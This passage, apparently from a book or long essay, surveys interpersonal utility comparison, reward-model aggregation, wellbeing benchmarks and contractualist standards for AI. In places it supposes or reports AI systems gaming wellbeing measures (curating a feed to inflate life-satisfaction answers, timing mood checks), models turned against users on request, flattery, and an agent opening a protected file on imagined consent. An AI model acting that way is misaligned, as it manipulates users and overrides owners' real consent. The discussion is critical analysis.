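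Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. If he is choosing between Ann and Bob, he can't tell from their preferences alone. Ann's utilities could all be multiplied by 100 and still fit her choices just as well, but Bob's claim to the ticket would then look much weaker. The aggregation theorem adds people's utilities but doesn't specify how many of Ann's units equal one of Bob's.

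Utilitarians need to compare people's gains and losses, while followers of maximin need to compare how well off people are. Suppose a ticket would raise either Ann from 2 to 5 or Bob from 8 to 12. A utilitarian gives it to Bob because his gain is larger, while someone following maximin gives it to Ann because she is worse off. If we subtract 7 from all Bob's figures, his gain is still 4, so the utilitarian still chooses him. But Bob now starts at 1, which makes him worse off than Ann, so maximin favours him too.

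Many economists, influenced by Lionel Robbins, have doubted that comparing different people's utilities means anything, because we can't look into other people's minds. Harsanyi thought they exaggerated the difficulty. In his view, the differences between people's utility functions have causes, such as their genes, upbringing and experiences. If *R* stands for all the characteristics of a person that matter and *A* for her situation, her utility is *V*(*A*, *R*), where *V* is the same function for everyone. Nobody knows exactly what *V* is, so our comparisons will often be wrong, especially across cultures, but a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. He was less confident about people who claim to love a very esoteric form of abstract art, because an outsider may be unable to tell great enjoyment from self-deception.

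Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If the concert would make Ann happier by six barely noticeable steps and Bob by four, Ann would gain more. This assumes that a barely noticeable step is worth the same to everyone. Because the method measures happiness, it also doesn't help compare preferences for things that don't make people happier.

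Another common proposal is to set each person's worst option at 0 and her best at 1. This is easy to do and treats people alike in one respect, but it doesn't measure how much anything matters to them. Someone choosing between two biscuits is treated as having as much at stake as someone choosing between two operations. With only two options, the method amounts to majority voting.

### Which preferences to count

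Harsanyi took the idea of excluding external preferences, which are preferences about what other people should get, from Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin had objected in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting them lets some people count twice. Suppose, adding numbers to one of his examples, that a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty swimmers want the pool, 50 theatregoers want the theatre, and 20 people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 to 50, but the theatre would win by 50 to 40 if only the people who would use one of them were counted. Dworkin argued that the swimmers benefit from the admirers' preferences as well as their own.

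The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody counts twice. Each admirer has one preference, which counts once, and leaving it out would mean not counting her at all.

Whether Hart is right depends on the town's aim. If the town wants to know which building would benefit people more, it needs a theory of wellbeing to decide whether an admirer gains from a pool she will never use. Overvold's restriction suggests that she doesn't, while Heathwood's theory allows that she might. If the town wants to give residents an equal say, it needs a theory of fairness to decide whether that includes a say over other people's share.

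Malicious preferences are a separate problem. If the 20 non-swimmers wanted the pool because they despised theatregoers, most of us would be more willing to ignore their preference than if they wanted it out of admiration. Double counting can't explain the difference, since the vote is 60 to 50 in both cases. We seem to share Harsanyi's view that malice gives people no claim on anyone else.

Excluding external preferences can also conflict with Harsanyi's own theorem. Suppose two sisters are thinking of giving their inheritance to their cousin. The sisters are fond of him, and all three would prefer him to have the money. If we count only self-regarding preferences, each sister would lose 3 and he would gain 4. The total change is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, so the sisters should keep the money even though everybody prefers that they give it away. This violates premise 3 if we apply the premise to what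 people want overall. Harsanyi could apply it only to self-regarding preferences, but then he would have to explain why agreement in those preferences matters more than agreement overall.

### Five people and a recipe

AI developers face these problems when they pool the ratings of many people. Suppose five people ask a chatbot for a cake recipe. Answer A is a little shorter, while answer B warns that the cake contains almonds. Three of the people can eat nuts, and the other two have allergies. Let us assume that we can compare their utilities, which are as follows:

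| Answer | Each of the three | Each of the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

If each person always picks the answer she values more, A wins 60% of comparisons. A reward model trained to predict these choices will score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though B has almost twice the total utility. Asking the same people another thousand times would not help, because they would give the same answers.

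Training can make the mistake worse. Suppose the original chatbot writes A and B equally often. If training reaches its optimum, the new chatbot will write A 60% of the time when *λ*, the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, is 1, and 98% of the time when *λ* is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimisation can magnify small errors in a reward model in this way.

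The same votes could also have come from people for whom A really was better. If three people valued A at 1 and B at 0, while two valued A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, A would again win 60% of comparisons, but the total would be 4 for A and 1.2 for B. Nobody who saw only the votes could tell these groups apart. Halpern and colleagues explain that, even if people choose noisily, pooled comparisons can reliably identify the answer with the higher total only if the probability of choosing an answer rises linearly with its advantage in utility.

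### Why pooled training behaves like a Borda count

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which answers are being compared. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against answers drawn at random from the set. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores if it has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. Ranking by Borda score tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that people either love or hate.

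Suppose we add a third recipe, B′, identical to B except for a spelling mistake, so everyone slightly prefers B to B′. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. B still beats A only 40% of the time, but it always beats B′, so it averages 70%. The reward model now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Here the near-copy happens to help the recipe with the higher total, but a misspelt copy of A would have helped A.

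This matters for chatbots because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others. But the remedy depends on how "close" is defined, and if the definition left out one short warning about almonds, A and B could count as copies.

Real reward models also have to score answers that nobody has rated, so they can't score every answer independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can make a model violate a more basic requirement, which is to respect unanimous preference. If the model has to calculate its scores as a weighted sum of fixed features, it can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers.

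### How much utility comparisons can lose

Researchers measure the possible loss by "distortion", which is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average a method achieves. Always giving the five people A gives a ratio of 3.5/1.8, or about 1.9.

People's choices can reveal more about how much they care when they make more mistakes. In the Boltzmann model of noisy choice, people make more errors when the options are close in value. The three people who can eat nuts barely prefer A, so they often pick B by mistake, while the two with allergies make fewer mistakes because they have more at stake. This information disappears as *β*, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, increases, because everyone then rarely makes mistakes.

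Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a formula for the lowest worst-case distortion that any method can guarantee with unlimited data and one comparison per person. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, it is:

(*β*/2) × (*e*^*β* + 1) / (*e*^*β* − 1)

The table applies the noise model to the five people. Its last column uses the formula to show how much of the best possible average utility a method can guarantee, regardless of people's utilities or the number of answers.

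| *β* | Comparisons that A wins | Best possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 92% |
| 5 | 38% | 39% |
| 10 | 44% | 20% |
| 20 | 53% | 10% |
| No mistakes | 60% | None |

These are worst cases, so a method may do much better in practice. Halpern and colleagues report that for large *β*, the worst-case distortion of ordinary reward modelling is at least about *β*, whereas the best possible is about *β*/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the better figure by looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in an average comparison. But it would still give A to our five people if they made no mistakes, because A beats B.

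Brodkey and colleagues show how to extend the best guarantee to several overlapping groups at once by letting the system respond differently to different groups. If a chatbot knew who had allergies, it could give B to those two people and A to the other three, for a total of 3.8, which is better than giving everyone the same answer. The researchers tested their method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This works well when people can have different coffees, but it wouldn't help a town that can afford only one building.

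Asking each person for more information could also help. With one comparison each, a population that doesn't care which answer it gets looks the same as one evenly divided between people with strong opposite preferences, because each answer wins half the time. A developer who wanted to avoid results that some people hate would need to tell these populations apart. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people in a population, under certain assumptions about their preferences. How long someone takes to choose may also show how strongly she feels.

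### What "welfare" means in these papers

Halpern and colleagues define welfare as the average reward across raters, where a person's reward is a number that explains her choices. Brodkey and colleagues use average utility, which in the coffee experiment means average ratings. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure how much utility a system produces compared with choosing at random between two options. These measure wellbeing only if people's choices or ratings reflect what is good for them.

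The bounds also assume that everyone has the same *β*. If one person chooses between two recipes almost at random and another nearly always picks the same one, the model gives the second person a larger stake in the choice, though she may just be more decisive. Assuming the same *β* is therefore a way of comparing people, and it would need its own defence, much as Ng needs to defend treating barely noticeable steps in happiness as equal.

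*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "social welfare" in yet another sense. Its measure depends on how accurately the training labels represent each person's preferences, and it can give extra weight to people whose preferences the labels represent badly. This is a sensible way to decide whose opinions to collect next. But suppose one of the five people has a nut allergy and doesn't know it. She prefers the shorter recipe, and a label that records this correctly raises this measure, although the recipe could put her in hospital.

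## Aiming at wellbeing directly, or at agreed standards

A chatbot that looked after the woman with the undiagnosed nut allergy would have to aim at something other than her preference. It could aim at her wellbeing, or follow a standard people agreed on, such as listing allergens in every recipe. Both alternatives can fail, sometimes in the same ways as aiming at preferences.

### Life satisfaction, mood and lists of goods

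Surveys of life satisfaction usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, often on a scale from 0 to 10. The question is easy to ask and lets each person decide what matters, but nobody has defined the units. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9. The second town has the higher average answer, at 6.5. But if people who answer 4, 6 and 9 actually have 2, 6 and 9 units of wellbeing, the first town has the higher average wellbeing, at 6 compared with 5.5.

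A system could raise Ana's answer without improving her life, for example by filling her feed with people who are worse off until she called her life an 8 instead of a 7. Adaptation can also hide a loss, as it seems to have done for the widows near Calcutta.

The effect of a single product on life satisfaction is also hard to detect. Suppose people's life satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a chatbot raises them by 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a developer would need about 6,300 people with the chatbot and as many without it. Ratings of single chatbot replies are much easier to collect, which helps explain why developers train on them.

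To measure momentary mood, researchers message people at random times to ask how they feel, or have them go through the previous day episode by episode. They can multiply the intensity of each feeling by how long it lasted, as with the pain in the cold-water experiment. This method fully counts duration but ignores what a pleasure is about. A system that maximised Ana's mood might write her novel for her if she enjoyed the praise, much like Nozick's experience machine. If the system also chose when to ask how she felt, it could learn to ask while she was laughing at a video.

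A list of goods can count achievement separately from pleasure. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) builds on a measure by Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard that covers happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning and purpose, character, social relationships, and financial security. The first five are ends in themselves, while financial security is included because it sustains the others. Sen and Nussbaum would instead ask what people are able to do. Someone who is fasting and someone who has no food both go hungry, but only the person fasting could eat. However, options nobody takes leave little evidence, and a government that maximised the number of options could add ones that nobody wants.

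A system that adds up the items on a list can trade away someone's friendships for money. Ruan and colleagues therefore propose limits on losses in any one area. They do not claim their framework is ready to serve as an AI's reward function. Somebody still has to choose the items and the limits. If the list includes poetry, a system that optimises the list will push people towards poetry, and a person who cares about none of the items could fairly call that paternalistic.

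### Hausman's case for keeping preferences

Hausman complained that "happiness" is ambiguous. The word can mean a passing feeling, a cheerful temperament or a favourable judgement of one's life. This matters in practice because a policy may raise one of these while lowering another. Preferences can at least reflect anything a person thinks is good for her, including things that don't affect her mood. Hausman accepted that information about happiness was sometimes useful.

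This is a good argument against making happiness the general measure in economics. It is weaker where we have reason to think people are choosing badly, as Ana may be, judging by her mood and sleep reports.

### Lehman and Ngo's four levels

In The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, the AI researcher Joel Lehman and the coach Amanda Ngo argue that developers need not settle these disputes first. People with different theories agree that close relationships, meaningful work and good feelings make lives go better. Lehman and Ngo suggest measuring AI systems at four levels, which they illustrate with autonomy:

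- **Capabilities:** can the model work out what someone is trying to achieve, and how skilled she already is?
- **Behaviours:** does it ask questions that help her think, or just give her answers?
- **Usage:** do people use it to help with tasks they find meaningful, or to do those tasks for them?
- **Impacts:** do people feel more able to do what matters to them, according to validated surveys?

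Only the last level measures how anyone's life is going. The others are useful to the extent that they predict it, and Lehman and Ngo want researchers to test whether they do.

They warn against optimising directly for a measure of wellbeing, because a measure that left out autonomy could lead a system to make people happy by taking decisions away from them. But they also suggest training models on feedback from therapists and on short-term signs of long-term wellbeing, which would make those measures targets. Developers could reduce the problem by training on some measures and keeping others only for testing.

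Lehman and Ngo also rely on more theory than they seem to. They say that human benefit must come down to people's lived experience, which many preference theorists and objective list theorists would deny.

### Benchmarks with no users

Most of the wellbeing benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test behaviour. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, put 1,229 questions to 28 language models. Most of the questions had set answers, and many came from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, nutrition and philosophy. The rest included requests for personal advice, and AI judges acting as experts scored the answers. The researchers combined the scores for seven areas of life using a geometric mean, which penalises a low score in any one area. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100.

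One of the seven areas, faith and spirituality, is not among VanderWeele's domains. He regarded religious community as a path to flourishing but not as one of its main components. The benchmark's developers added the area partly based on research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. o3 scored only 43 in this area, and without it the model's total would have been 78. Religious users and atheists may disagree about whether the area belongs on the list, and testing more models wouldn't settle that.

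*Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes HumaneBench, which tests models against eight principles, including respect for users' attention and concern for their long-term wellbeing. Its developers gave 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight, and used AI models to score the answers. All 15 behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. When the researchers told them to disregard people's wellbeing, more than two-thirds became actively harmful, and only four still behaved acceptably. This is useful evidence of how easily someone can turn a model against its users. But in *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, one of the benchmark's developers acknowledges that HumaneBench examines single exchanges, whereas finding out whether a chatbot fosters dependence requires following people over time.

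MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test with longer conversations. An AI model played teenage and adult users in 48,540 conversations with ten other models, and an AI judge decided whether particular behaviours occurred. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They were worst at supporting people's learning, and often did students' thinking for them.

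A panel of outside experts checked some of these verdicts, and the majority agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of cases. But the experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A verdict that matches the majority may therefore reflect only one side of a real dispute about what helps people. The developers say their scores do not directly measure effects on users.

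Experts may find it easier to agree about more specific harms. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays for the company Mpathic's benchmark on suicide risk. The chatbots generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. To score these conversations, the clinicians needed a view about how to respond to someone in danger, but not a complete account of the good life.

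### Evidence from real people

None of these benchmarks measured real users' wellbeing. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* did ask 1,025 Americans about AI's overall influence on their lives, and 79% said it was positive, while only about 4% said it was negative. This is encouraging, but people can't easily tell how their lives would have gone without AI. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants liked the flattering chatbot despite its apparent social harm.

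Randomised trials can make the comparison that people can't make for themselves, but Ruan and colleagues found few that estimate the effect of using chatbots. One trial they discuss compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that went without one. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships. A developer who counted advice as a success whenever someone followed it would have missed the lack of long-term benefit in the trials that Sharma and colleagues mention.

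### Letting people choose their own idea of flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should support flourishing without imposing one idea of it. They distinguish guidance a user has consented to from goals someone else sets for her. Ana might authorise an assistant to remind her at nine that she meant to read, while another user might want an assistant that just does what he asks.

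This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but it means the assistant would aim at Ana's considered preference about how to live instead of her wellbeing. It would serve that preference even if she asked for help with a career that would make her life go worse. Her authorisation would also count for less if months on the app had shaped it. Someone who wants to promote wellbeing directly must therefore either overrule people in some cases or defer to their preferences.

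### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preference satisfaction as the general aim. They think a system with a narrow job should meet criteria suited to that job. A translation system, for example, should translate accurately, even if a customer would enjoy a more flattering version of his letter. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, because a single person's preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. Different systems could have different negotiated standards.

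This fits the way raters such as Joan already work, and it can make a system easier to check. An auditor may be able to tell from one transcript that an assistant lied, but finding out whether the assistant made anyone's life worse could take thousands of people and several months.

But the people writing the standard might disagree about what a good assistant would do if Ana asked for another hour of videos. Some might say it should give her what she asks for, and others that it should look after her interests. They would then still be choosing between preferences and wellbeing, though for assistants in general rather than just for Ana.

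### Simulated agreements

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests how an AI system could find standards that people would agree to. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate, but this is usually too slow and expensive. The system could instead simulate a negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule, or apply a rule that people had already agreed to. It would save the more demanding methods for unusual or important cases.

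They define the ideal agreement as the one with the most "mutual benefit", which they suggest measuring by multiplying together everyone's gains:

mutual benefit of *x* = Δ*u*₁(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Here Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*) is how much person *i* gains from arrangement *x*, compared with having no agreement. Levine and colleagues say that these gains can be in preferences or in welfare, but the choice can change the result. Suppose Ana and her flatmate want their assistant to switch off the wifi at night, either at ten or at midnight. Measured by preferences, Ana gains 1 and her flatmate gains 4 if it goes off at ten, and each gains 3 if it goes off at midnight. The products are 4 and 9, so the assistant should choose midnight. But if switching off at ten would help Ana sleep much better, each might gain 4 in wellbeing from ten o'clock, while Ana might gain 2 and her flatmate 3 from midnight. The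 products would be 16 and 6, so the assistant should choose ten.

The formula needs somebody to fix the scale for each person's gains, although, like Gauthier's bargain, it seems to avoid comparing one person's gains with another's. The scale matters because Levine and colleagues subtract the effort of working out the answer from the product. Suppose that, measured by preferences, an existing house rule leads to ten o'clock, with a product of 4, while simulating a negotiation leads to midnight, with a product of 9, but takes 6 more units of effort. The assistant should follow the rule, because 9 − 6 is less than 4. If we multiply Ana's numbers by 10, the products become 40 and 90, and the assistant should simulate the negotiation, because 90 − 6 is more than 40.

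Levine and colleagues tested the approach on 240 cases that AI agents might face. In the hard ones, everyone would benefit if the agent broke a common rule. In one type of case, the agent had to decide whether to open a protected file when it could not reach the research collaborator who owned it. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right. Models told to apply rules used far less computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models allowed to choose between the two methods had results in between.

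The researchers themselves decided which answers counted as correct, using the same idea of mutual benefit that the models were told to apply in the negotiation prompt. So the experiment is good evidence that models can follow the method, but not that the method gives the right answers.

Some of the hard cases also raise the problem that Dworkin found in Posner's argument. Levine and colleagues suggest that a property owner would consent to damage that benefited her, "thus waiving" her rights. But nobody has asked the owner, so she has waived nothing. Perhaps the agent may still act in an emergency, but that needs a different justification. Levine and colleagues' example of a New Year's Eve party is more convincing because all the affected neighbours have actually agreed to noise after the town's 10 p.m. limit.

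### What comes back when people choose the standards

People still consider preferences and wellbeing when they choose the standards, but this is less damaging than it may sound. People who negotiate a rule can know what their answers will be used for, as Sobel's autonomy principle requires. A system that follows the rule, instead of searching for whatever raises a user's score, has less to gain by changing what she wants. Some reasons for choosing a rule, such as Scanlon's objection to treating one group as unfit to serve on juries, also have little to do with preferences or wellbeing.

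Bargaining power is a more serious problem. If an app's developers and its most enthusiastic users write the standard, it may suit them and neglect children, people who don't use the app, and others who aren't represented. Those people would need to appeal to something besides the agreement, such as the harm it does them, to show that it was unfair. A measure of wellbeing would therefore be useful for criticising an agreed standard, even if no system optimised for that measure.

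### How two developers mix the aims

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 combines several of these aims. It asks Claude to consider a user's request, her deeper goals and unstated expectations, her right to make her own decisions, and her long-term wellbeing. It regards reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, a test of informed preference. On wellbeing, it appeals to what people have learned about being a good influence in someone's life. It treats flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. If a user wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards respecting her choice.

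OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, puts more emphasis on following instructions. It presents the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers within limits OpenAI sets. Under the spec, the assistant may briefly mention that a request might conflict with a user's own long-term goals, but it should then respect her decision. It also should not flatter people. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on supporting users' ties with other people and not encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant.

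Suppose Ana asks for help writing a message to cut off contact with her sister. Under either document, the assistant could express a doubt and then help. The main difference is what it could base the doubt on. OpenAI's wording points first to Ana's own goals, though its section on ties with other people goes beyond those goals. Anthropic's wording more openly allows a concern for her wellbeing that doesn't depend on any goal she has mentioned.

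Neither document gives wellbeing and autonomy fixed weights. This seems sensible, because a system that maximised a weighted sum could harm someone and still score well by pleasing her enough. But without fixed weights, much depends on the model's judgement, which depends on how the developer trained it. These documents state what the developers want their systems to do, and only studies of users can show whether this makes users' lives go better.

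### Matching the target to the job

The less a system can affect a person's life or preferences, the safer it is to give her what she asks for. Software can sort a spreadsheet for someone without a theory of her wellbeing. An adviser that talks to her every day has more influence over what she wants, so her approval is weaker evidence that it is helping. A government usually can't get everyone's consent, and its choices affect people who would have preferred something else.

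| Situation | Reasonable target | Main danger | Check on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task, such as translating a letter | What the user asks for, done to the standard of the job | The user can't see a mistake | A competent person reviews a sample of the work |
| Personal adviser | The user's informed preferences, with firm limits on flattery, deception and encouraging dependence | The adviser shapes the preferences it serves | A randomised trial that measures mood, relationships and people's later verdicts, with none of these used in training |
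| Agent whose actions affect other people | Rules that those people have actually agreed to, or existing law where they have not | The agent treats imagined consent as real | Audits of what it did, and a way for people outside the agreement to complain |
| Public policy | Several publicly chosen goods, with a minimum for each person; preferences serve as evidence where people know their options | Officials impose their own list, or an average hides who loses | Separate data on health, income and life satisfaction, broken down by group, and a chance for voters to change the list |
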